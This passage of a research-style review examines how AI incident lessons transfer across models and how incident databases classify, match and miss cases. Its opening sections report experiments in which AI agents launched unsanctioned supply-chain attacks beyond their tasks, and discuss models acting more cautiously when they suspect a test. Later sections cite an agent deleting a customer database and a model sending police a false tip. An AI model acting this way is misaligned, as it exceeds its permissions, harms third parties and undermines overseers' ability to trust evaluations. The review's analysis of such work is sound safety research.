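Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of zero in the table, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to, such as being unable to open an account, so its rate might well rise in a setting with fewer obstacles. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because 153 of its 200 runs filled the model's context window before they were due to end.

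The rates also vary a great deal with the setting. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often carried on with the attack when AISI started them partway through Mythos 5's record, but they tried to deliver malicious code in 1 per cent or fewer of the new scenarios. Part of the difference arises because the first experiment counted preparation as an attack and the second counted only delivery. In September, however, when Anthropic simulated one of its own incidents, the same two models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, against about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did worse than its successors in every setting, but the 1 per cent rate for Opus 5 did not hold even in another simulation of a similar failure, so nobody should expect it to hold in an ordinary office.

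Engineers can also use scenarios like these to apply a lesson to a new product before anything goes wrong there. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AISI tested that model for the same kind of behaviour before its public release and found more of it than in earlier OpenAI models. An engineer with such a test can count how often the behaviour occurs, rather than judge from a written account whether the July incident is relevant. The test covers only the second and third steps of transfer, though, and somebody still has to act on the result.

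All of these experiments involve security exercises, in which the agent's job is to attack things. Järviniemi and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about other kinds of work.

### Better training or suspicion of a test

Anthropic's newer models behaved far better than Mythos 5 in both Anthropic's and AISI's experiments. If changes to Anthropic's training caused the improvement, it would be a good example of a lesson reaching other models. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test.

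Two kinds of suspicion can distort the results in opposite directions. A model that suspects its surroundings are fake might attack more freely than it would in real life, since nobody would get hurt. If it suspects that somebody is testing its conduct, it may behave better than it otherwise would.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a model suspecting that its surroundings are fake. In 89 per cent of its runs in AISI's new scenarios, it correctly reasoned that the replies to its commands were fabricated. Its rate of 32 per cent may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks were still outside the limits of the task. They add that models can be wrong about whether a target is fake, as Mythos 5 was in July, so believing that it is fake shouldn't excuse attacking it.

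The dispute about Anthropic's newer models concerns their suspicion that their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, though it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time when researchers later asked what the exercise was for. The newer Anthropic models did both much more often. As an invented example, suppose a model attacks in 20 per cent of runs when it suspects nothing and never attacks when it suspects a test. If suspicion rises from 2 to 80 per cent of runs between versions, the measured attack rate falls from 19.6 to 4 per cent, even though the model's behaviour outside tests does not change.

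Anthropic has some direct evidence for the effect of training. Its September assessment reports that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. This experiment changed the training itself, which AISI couldn't do. But it measured biased reasoning, not attacks, and the model's suspicion that it was being tested could have affected this result too.

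AISI's evidence is also indirect. Its researchers read the records and thought that suspicion of being tested generally led models not to attack. A model that had become more cautious for other reasons might also mention tests more often, so the association doesn't prove that suspicion caused the restraint.

To settle the question, someone would have to change how strongly a model suspects it is being tested, leave everything else about it alone, and see whether the attacks come back. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic reports how common such awareness is but says little or nothing about how much it changes behaviour. On Anthropic's measure, awareness of a test influenced a choice in 43 per cent of audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. Until someone measures the effect,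 AISI's caution is better founded, because the fall in attacks is compatible with a lesson learned but isn't yet evidence of one.

### Errors that models share across companies

Supply-chain attacks by agents are unusual. In most AI incidents, a model gets something wrong, as when the scribe falsely recorded a drug habit. For these incidents, the case for learning from another vendor's model depends on whether different models make the same mistakes.

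*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants' CVs. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make similar errors. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

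Some of this agreement may be less worrying than it looks. Exam questions often include one wrong answer that is much more tempting than the others, to people as well as to models. When the official answer is mistaken, good models that answer correctly will all be marked wrong. Even so, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same tendency with a different measure of similarity. It reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. Today's models are much more capable than the ones in either study, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

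Shared errors make another vendor's incident more relevant, but they also weaken one of the most obvious remedies, having a second model check the first. Suppose a clinic's AI scribe gets 10 per cent of its statements wrong. The clinic checks them with another company's model, which has the same error rate and misses an error only when it makes the same one. If the two models err independently and each error is equally likely to be any of three possible mistakes, about 0.3 per cent of statements are wrong and get past the checker (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3). If the checker instead errs on half of the statements that the scribe gets wrong, and makes the same mistake in 60 per cent of those cases, 3 per cent get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6), nine times as many. A clinic that copied a two-model check from a rival's postmortem might therefore get much less protection than it expected.

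Wrong answers and harmful actions seem to have different causes, which could explain why models share errors even though AISI found attack rates ranging from zero to 60 per cent among models from just two companies. A model's wrong answers depend largely on the text it learned from, much of which is common to the whole industry. Its actions when it is stuck on a task seem to depend more on later training, which differs between companies and even between versions of one company's model. A developer can therefore reasonably assume that its own model could make a rival's factual errors, and test for them. A report of reckless behaviour by a rival's agent is also a good reason to run a test, but it is a poor predictor of the result.

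### Whether designers use past incidents

Lessons from past incidents help only if the people who build AI products think of them when designing new ones. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built *Farsight* to remind them. The tool works alongside the program in which a developer writes and tests prompts for a new application. It compares the developer's prompt with reports in the AI Incident Database and displays headlines about similar cases. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom it might affect and what harm it might do, and the developer can edit these suggestions.

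The researchers tested Farsight with 42 people who build prototypes of AI applications. Participants listed an application's possible harms on their own, both before and after using Farsight, a lighter version of it, or a conventional guide to anticipating harms. After using Farsight, participants were better at identifying harms without help, and they rated it more useful and easier to use than the conventional guide. They also said they thought more about end users and about harms beyond the immediate ones.

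The improvement remained when participants no longer had the tool, which is encouraging. But Farsight displays incident headlines and machine-generated harms together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the incidents. The headlines may have accounted for most of it by convincing people that the danger was real. The generated list could also have accounted for nearly all of it, in which case a developer could get the same benefit without an incident database. An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing four groups that see only headlines, only generated harms, both, or neither.

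The number of harms a person can list is also only an indirect measure of safety. Someone who lists more has completed the second step of transfer, recognising what is relevant, but may still build the same product. Some harms on a longer list may be far-fetched, and a team that spends its time on those could miss the likely ones.

In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness of AI Harms*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) had students on a university AI ethics course explore the database, and analysed what they wrote about it. The students came away with a better sense of how common and how serious AI harms are, and with more urgency about safe design and holding organisations to account. They worked with the incidents themselves, so the study avoids Farsight's problem of mixing incidents with other material. However, it was qualitative and took place in a single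 course, whose students were spending the term on exactly this subject. The study is evidence that browsing incidents changes attitudes, but it doesn't test whether a student who has read about a failed translation system would design a better one, or even remember the case a year later.

### Why readers miss a relevant case

Psychologists have studied this kind of remembering for decades, using simpler materials. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten usually finds it without help.

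Before they saw the medical puzzle, some participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads to it, so the general divides the army into small groups that advance along different roads and arrive together. The same strategy solves the puzzle. In one experiment, 92 per cent of people solved it when the researchers told them that a story they had read might help. Only 20 per cent of those who had read the story solved it without that hint.

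So nearly everyone could apply the story, but few thought to. Recalling a relevant case is even harder for developers using a database of AI incidents, since they may have read it months ago among hundreds of others, if at all. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) found that people are mostly reminded of stories with similar surface features, such as characters and objects. When the same people judged which stories were good analogies, they relied much more on whether the stories had similar causal structures. This would help explain why the developers of a minutes app might never think of the medical scribe.

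Farsight's headlines work much like Gick and Holyoak's hint, because they alert developers to an earlier case that may be relevant to their design. The hint was always right in the laboratory, but a tool that matches prompts to incidents will often pick irrelevant incidents, and developers who see enough of these will stop reading the headlines.

Another remedy is to have people compare cases. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that people who read two stories with the same underlying solution were more likely to apply it than people who had read one. Comparing the stories helped them describe the principle apart from the details of the stories, and those who described it best were the most likely to use it.

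In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) gave management students the same two cases, which illustrated one bargaining strategy in two different businesses. Some students compared the cases, and the others studied them one at a time. In a later negotiation, those who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely as the others to use the strategy. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) again found a marked advantage for comparison among people new to negotiation. The more help people got in making the comparison, the more often they used the strategy face to face.

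This suggests an easy change to how people read incident reports, which is to compare them. A safety team could ask what the Replit deletion and the AISI incident have in common. One involved a customer's database and the other a security exercise, and the models and the harms were different, but in both, only the agent's own restraint was there to stop it. A reader who has worked that out from two cases is more likely to notice it in a third. The two cases do have to share a mechanism, because comparing two incidents only because both happened in hospitals might teach people to look for the setting instead.

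The negotiation experiments are closer to working life than the puzzle about rays, but participants still received a well-chosen lesson and then a situation where it applied. Real incident reports often leave the cause uncertain, and the next project may not have a matching problem, so a reader who is good at seeing analogies may also see false ones.

None of the experiments followed a product into use and counted the harm it did. Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose a type of product causes harm once in every 10,000 uses, and showing its designers relevant incident reports would halve that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47 harmful events in the group whose designers had not seen the reports, which means nearly half a million uses in each group. They would also need many separate design teams, because with only one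 team in each group, the result would mostly reflect which team was better. AI companies have enough users and teams, but to run the trial a company would have to withhold incident reports from some of its designers.

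## How databases classify incidents and match them to new uses

Designers need a way to find relevant incident reports among thousands of others. Databases can label each incident using a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories that users can filter by. Software can also compare incidents with a description of a planned product and list the closest matches.

### Labels for causes and labels for harms

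Some taxonomies sort incidents by cause, and others by harm. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), a detailed taxonomy of causes designed for AIID. Annotators record the system's purpose, the technology its developers used, and the technical faults that led to the harm.

News stories nearly always reveal a system's purpose, but they often omit the technology and rarely establish the fault. The annotator therefore starts with the purpose and looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose. The annotator uses those incidents and expert knowledge to infer which technology the system probably used, then infers the likely faults in a similar way. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential" and links it to a passage in the reports.

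Pittaras and McGregor marked 51 per cent of the labels in the first 41 incidents they labelled as only "potential". The average incident had 3.8 labels for technical causes, so an engineer who looks up an incident may find several possible faults and no way to choose between them. There is also a risk that annotators will treat someone else's guess about an earlier incident as evidence when they label a later one.

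The MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects AI risks from published sources, has a much coarser causal taxonomy. According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, it covers who or what was responsible (a human, an AI or something else), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, classifies incidents by harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that could occur, and advises users to adapt the framework to their own data. In the version for the AI Incident Database (AIID), tangible harm means observable injury, loss or damage, while intangible harm often depends on social norms or culture.

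MIT's domain taxonomy also belongs to the harm family. It has seven domains, such as misinformation, and more than 20 subdomains. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, notes that the taxonomy has no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or property damage, because it classifies types of risk. Mylius added a severity scale based on CSET's categories to cover these harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) argues that existing taxonomies mostly serve practitioners and governments, and proposes one that the wider public can understand.

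### One incident under four taxonomies

The "good morning" arrest is incident 72 in AIID. *Facebook apologizes after wrong translation sees Palestinian man arrested* (2017) reports that the man was a construction worker who had put the Arabic greeting under a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer. Because of Facebook's mistranslation, police suspected he was planning an attack with the bulldozer. They released him hours later when they realised the mistake.

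Pittaras and McGregor use this incident as their worked example and give its goal as "Translation". The other labels in the table are illustrative.

| Taxonomy | Labels for incident 72 | Use to somebody running another system |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: translation (known). Technology: neural network (potential). Fault: too little training data in the man's dialect (potential) | Find other translation failures, and test the new system on dialects |
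| MIT causal | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Leave out scams and other deliberate misuse |
| CSET | Harm occurred, to one person's rights | Judge how serious a similar error could be |
| MIT domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations: lack of capability or robustness | Find unreliable systems in any sector |

Suppose a hospital plans to use AI to translate patients' messages for its nurses. "Translation" is the most useful label to search by because it leads to similar cases. "After deployment" barely narrows the search, since an older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classed only 2 per cent of incidents as pre-deployment. It labelled 51 per cent of incidents as intentional, so excluding those would cut the list by about half.

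According to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. That fact might help the hospital most, but none of these labels includes it. GMF leaves it out because GMF covers only technical causes. The hospital could have somebody who reads the patient's language check any alarming message before staff act on it, a safeguard that would work whatever the technical fault was. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which draws on AI incidents, warns that measures aimed only at models could neglect failures of human oversight and harms from the way organisations integrate AI into their work.

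### Why two people choose different labels

The mistranslation could reasonably go under several of MIT's domains. It shows a lack of capability, it is discrimination if the software works worse for Arabic speakers, and it is misinformation because the translated text was false. A user who filters by one domain will miss the incident if the annotator chose another. Sidhu and colleagues think several taxonomies are useful because people can use them to answer different questions. They leave open whether any single taxonomy can cover every incident without overlaps and still be detailed enough to be informative.

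Labels for technology also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy from before the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Labels can also become too broad. "Transformer Neural Network", one of GMF's example labels, narrowed a search in 2022 but now fits nearly every product that generates text. "Translation" has lasted better because people still want the same thing from translation software, however it works.

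Even with a good set of labels, annotators disagree. Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently and colleagues reviewed their work, but according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page, mistakes still happen. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harm was especially hard to classify because it was often unclear whether it had definitely occurred or only might have.

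Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two coders agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

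Coders seem to agree more when they have better information. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used internal records to sort 156 failures in services that run AI models into four root causes, such as infrastructure failures and model configuration failures. When they relabelled 31 of the incidents, kappa was 0.89. But four broad causes are easier to agree on than dozens of narrow ones, so journalists' lack of facts may not be the only reason news-based labels are unreliable. Agreement also doesn't make a label correct, since two coders who read the same mistaken article may well agree on the wrong cause.

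### How much of the database has labels

Human annotators have labelled only part of AIID. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, it held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* reports that a language-model pipeline has classified every incident under both MIT taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues' statement that nobody has applied any taxonomy across the full database is therefore now true only of human labels.

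In the version Mylius described in 2025, a model first summarises an incident's reports and assigns the risk labels. In a separate request, a model then rates the severity of each harm from a structured list, without the original articles' commentary, because that commentary had contributed to wrong ratings. Spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

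The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how the project has since compared models with a consensus of human experts. For ordered scales such as severity, the project measures agreement with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than near misses. According to the *Incident Timeline* page, the tool agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is probably good enough for studying broad trends, but it is less reassuring for an engineer who needs the right label on a particular incident, because experts themselves often disagree.

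A reader can therefore filter the whole database by MIT's broad categories, but only a fraction of it by GMF's technical causes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident View* now also lists possible causes that the model identified for each incident. These can suggest things to check, but a model that reads only news articles can't recover facts the journalists didn't have.

### Where one incident ends

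An editor has to decide where an incident begins and ends before anyone can label it. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. The harm has no obvious end either, since many children went into foster care. An editor could record a single incident or a separate one for each family.

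Widely used products raise the same question. A translation tool can make the same offensive error for many people, and a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely gives false information. Paeth and colleagues also describe investigations that group several Tesla crashes without giving the details needed to tell them apart. Merging such cases saves work but can remove the details a reader in another setting most needs. If some drivers were watching the road and others weren't, a single record of all the crashes may not show which group the car's warnings helped.

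The choice also affects counting. Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework, SORT, in which an analyst defines the subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe before counting. For the medical scribe, the question might be, "Among patients whose appointments an AI scribe records, how many have a false statement added to their notes each year?" The subject is the patients, the opportunity is the recorded appointment, the risk event is the false statement, and the timeframe is a year.

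Mengesha and colleagues tried SORT on conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, to find out how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. A language model found two fully matching AIID incidents from 2024 and 12 from 2025. The two from 2024 each concerned one person's suicide. The 12 from 2025 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three broader accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. Those 12 records covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful events.

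Harm therefore rose sixfold or at least 5,000-fold, depending on what the analyst counts. Neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became, because most of the larger increase probably comes from the broader accounts, which had no equivalent in 2024. SORT also requires an estimate of exposure, the number of times the harm could have happened. If harm grows more slowly than exposure, the framework classes the trend as "mitigating", which suggests that existing safeguards are working. The analyst should not give an estimate if experts' plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

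SORT also produces partial matches, which can be useful for transfer. A search for cases in which a chatbot helped a teenager die by suicide would also return cases of adults who died in similar circumstances. The adult cases don't belong in the count, but a company that makes a chatbot for teenagers should read them.

### Matching incidents by intended use

A company with a new product usually doesn't know which label to search for. Kornilova and colleagues describe a way to start from the product instead. Trustible, a company that sells an AI governance platform, developed the method, which has four steps:

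1. A language model reads an incident and writes a plausible statement of what the system was for, as somebody might have written it before launch.
2. The company's entry for its own planned system gets the same treatment, which removes details about matters such as data handling and approvals.
3. Software converts each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
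4. The software compares the product's embedding with those of the incidents and returns the closest.

Kornilova and colleagues don't specify the measure of similarity, but a common choice is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b with two numbers each, it is:

cos(a, b) = (a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub>) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of a<sub>1</sub>² + a<sub>2</sub>², and |b| is the length of b, calculated the same way. A cosine of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that they are perpendicular.

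Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns turning speech into notes and the second for how much it concerns medicine. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, most with no obvious meaning. The description of an app that writes office minutes might be (4, 0), and that of a tool that reads X-rays (0, 3). A plain statement of the scribe's purpose might be (4, 3). A news report about the scribe inventing a patient's drug use might be (4, 8), because it would contain much more medical detail.

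| Text about the scribe incident | Similarity to the minutes app | Similarity to the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| News report (4, 8) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Statement of intended use (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The incident looks most relevant to the X-ray tool when compared by the news report, but to the minutes app when compared by intended use. Kornilova and colleagues' own example is a code-completion tool that produced unlicensed code. That incident could be matched to a company whose coding assistant runs on an entirely different system.

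One argument for matching incidents by intended use is that vendor and model names are a poor guide to relevance. Another is that companies often keep much of their documentation confidential, so a matching system has to work with whatever they are willing to disclose. A short statement of purpose reveals much less than a full technical description.

Experiments give some support to both matching incidents by use and matching them by model. AI models from different companies share many factual errors, which favours matching by use. But rates of reckless behaviour vary widely between models, so a company whose agent runs on Mythos 5 has good reason to look up that model by name, whatever the agent is for. Databases could easily offer both kinds of search.

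A more serious weakness is that products with different purposes can fail in the same way. With both Replit's coding agent and the UK AI Security Institute's hacking agents, only the agent's own restraint could have prevented harm. Statements of intended use would not include this shared flaw, so someone building an agent that pays invoices might not find either case. The method probably works best when a system's purpose largely determines how it fails, as with translation.

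Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. AIID is skewed towards events that attracted media or academic attention, so finding no match doesn't mean that a product is safe. The language model may also misstate a system's purpose.

They give no figures for the software's accuracy. To measure it, people who know a product well could read several hundred incidents and mark the relevant ones without seeing the software's choices. Researchers could then count how many of the relevant incidents the software found and how many of its suggestions were irrelevant. An independent test would be especially welcome because Trustible sponsors AIID and Kornilova is Trustible's director of machine learning, although AIID states that Trustible didn't sponsor the post.

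*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) links incidents to uses through a fixed list of 171 work tasks. A language model rated how much each task was involved in each of 286 workplace incidents, and researchers checked a random sample of 100. Only 214 incidents involved any task on the list, and 78 tasks appeared in no incident. A fixed list makes it easy to see why two cases match, but it can't be used to match incidents whose tasks aren't on it.

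### Linking new reports to old incidents

A related but much easier task is matching a new article to an incident already in AIID. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could do this, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. The best system compared embeddings of each report's title and description with those of the incidents, and placed the right incident in its top three 98.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 77.2 per cent with titles alone, and 58.4 per cent for a conventional method based on shared words.

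Top-three accuracy was a little lower when Russo and colleagues trained the system on reports in chronological order, which is closer to how an editor would use it. It ranged from 88.3 to 95.3 per cent, depending on how many reports the system had learned from. Every report in the dataset belonged to a known incident, so the system never had to recognise a new event.

These scores are weak evidence of whether software can find lessons for another product. In one incident, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. Two articles about it will both mention Amazon, a robot and bear repellent. A factory manager who needs the same lesson may have a different robot and a tank of solvent, and would not mention Amazon or bear repellent. The software could save editors a lot of time and still be poor at matching the incident to that factory. Russo and colleagues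 recognise that their approach may overlook causal mechanisms that the text doesn't describe.

### What researchers have learned from whole collections

Some researchers look across hundreds or thousands of incidents for patterns that no single report can show. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept the criticism that AIID's media reports usually contain too little technical detail for developers to avoid the same mistakes. They used the database to study accountability instead. Of 962 incidents, only 48 had a report tagged as a response, meaning a public acknowledgement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible.

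Richards and colleagues compared similar incidents that did and did not bring a response. Having an obvious culprit didn't make accountability more likely. Many incidents brought few or no formal responses even though a large technology company had both built and deployed the system. The strongest demands for action and new laws came after incidents, mostly deepfakes, in which nobody knew who was responsible. There was also tentative evidence that organisations harmed in an incident got more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

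These patterns come from only 48 cases and could easily change as the database grows. Editors also began tagging responses only in 2023, so they may have missed some earlier ones. The findings could help a regulator decide where companies need a legal duty to respond, but an engineer would learn little from them about what to change in a product. Richards and colleagues mention one exception to the lack of technical detail, the first self-driving car crash to kill a pedestrian. Official investigators published their findings on the crash, and a researcher used these and other reports to identify 24 sources of risk.

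Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) came closer to identifying causes in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They coded 499 generative AI incidents from AIID and AIAAIC by who was harmed, how, and which of 14 "failure modes" contributed. Most incidents involved failures in how people used the system, including deliberate misuse, and most harmed somebody other than the user. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most victims were direct users. Lessons about protecting users may therefore transfer poorly to generative AI, although the findings may differ partly because the earlier researchers classified incidents with language models and Li and colleagues did it by hand.

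Li and colleagues recommend non-technical measures such as public disclosure, education about AI and careful regulation. They base these recommendations on what they found in the databases, but warn that publicly reported incidents may not reflect how common each harm is. A voice-cloning scam is more likely to make the news than an error in a meeting summary. When reports didn't establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong.

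The failure modes also cover only the nearest cause. Li and colleagues would probably code the drug use that the scribe invented as "hallucination", the usual term for text that a model makes up. A developer would learn that this type of error happens in practice, but not why the scribe made it or why the doctor didn't catch it.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works*, classified what people did after incidents. They started from MIT's taxonomy of AI risk mitigations, which its developers had compiled from 13 existing frameworks rather than from real incidents. They used language-model prompts to extract explicit mitigation actions from 6,893 of 9,705 news articles and sort them. About 40 per cent of the labels fell outside the original taxonomy, so they added four categories: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial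 and market controls, and avoidance and denial.

The new categories show that much of the response to AI failures comes from courts, regulators and markets, which frameworks written in advance had largely left out. They are mostly evidence about accountability. "Avoidance and denial" belongs in a record of what organisations did, but denying a problem doesn't mitigate it. Popchanovska and colleagues also counted articles, so a failure covered in 50 news stories could contribute far more labels than one with a single story.

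Despite its title, the study doesn't establish what works. Most news stories about an AI failure appear within days or weeks. By then, a journalist can report that a company has switched off a feature or promised a new safeguard, but nobody yet knows whether the change will prevent the next failure.

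## Which incidents go unreported and what reports leave out

Many AI incidents never enter a public database, which distorts counts and comparisons. When an incident is recorded, the record often lacks facts that someone running a different system would need, which weakens the lesson of that case.

### How incidents stay out of the record

Somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Studying model behaviour is part of Anthropic's business, but a small firm whose agent answers customers' emails may never check what the agent has done.

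Automatic monitoring leaves many incidents for people to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. That figure excludes incidents that nobody noticed. Harms spread thinly over many people are the hardest to notice. If a CV screener rejects slightly too many applicants over 50, no single applicant has much reason to suspect it.

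People who notice an incident may still not report it. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, which analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that both developers and users of AI report too little. Developers have a legal reason not to report. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another engineer.

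If nobody involved in an incident comes forward, reporting it falls to journalists, who need a story with an identifiable system and preferably an identifiable victim. In *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok criticise the AI Incident Database (AIID) for having no entry for the fall in Japanese and US share prices on 5 August 2024, which the International Monetary Fund linked to algorithmic trading. Many firms' programs may have contributed to that fall without any one of them malfunctioning. Some trading algorithms also follow simple rules that few people would call AI, so the omission could reflect the database's scope as well as a gap in its coverage.

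Language also affects which incidents are recorded, although nobody has measured by how much. Kumar and colleagues searched in English for their registry of AI agent incidents and relied on AIID's English summaries for some events elsewhere. They didn't record the country or the language of the sources, so they can't estimate what they missed. The registry would probably not include a failure that only a Bengali newspaper covered.

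### Harm to workers

Recorded incidents can also be hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched two collections in August 2024 for incidents that affected workers. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) let users filter by "affected stakeholders", and a search for workers in the United States since January 2023 returned 600 incidents. AIM labelled 35 per cent of these (about 210) as future threats, meaning harm that had not yet happened, compared with 25 per cent of its incidents overall.

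AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents and searched the attached reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". The searches found 126 incidents, 57 of which involved AI affecting people's work. Those 57 included all six incidents found with "scheduling" but only 11 of the 33 found with "compensation", a word reporters also use for payments to victims.

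These totals don't show that AIM captures ten times as much harm to workers as AIID, because Ledford excluded speculative harms from the 57 but not from the 600, and the searches covered different periods and places. The 57 may also be too low, because the search would have missed a report on a warehouse algorithm if the report used none of the seven terms.

Both collections reflect journalists' choices about which workers to write about and how to describe what happened to them. In AIM, future threats to workers were especially prominent in arts and entertainment. A warehouse safety manager could find many articles about actors who fear replacement and few about injuries from a badly configured picking robot, regardless of which is more common.

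### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about events that matter to their finances, so their filings could provide an account of AI incidents that doesn't depend on the press. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often the filings do this. They started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 listed American companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special filings for the 12 months after each incident.

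The company identified the incident in only four of the 307 cases (1.3 per cent). In three more, it mentioned a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence without clearly describing the incident behind it. The filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm for 278 incidents, and nothing related for the other 22. The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of those 278 cases.

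*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which covers more than 30,000 US filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. Many of the warnings were generic or lacked detail on how the company would reduce the risk, and the filings contained almost nothing about what had already gone wrong with AI.

The incidents that reached the filings mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Companies that mention an incident in a filing are more likely to explain what it cost than how it happened. None of the sample's 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared in the filings, nor did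 any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

The law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a chatbot's mistake rarely matters to the finances of a company the size of Alphabet, so Chincholikar and Chawla avoid accusing companies of hiding incidents. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the sample, but large companies don't fully explain the lack of disclosure. Without the five companies that had the most incidents, 92.5 per cent of the remaining cases still had neither a specific disclosure nor a directly related legal disclosure.

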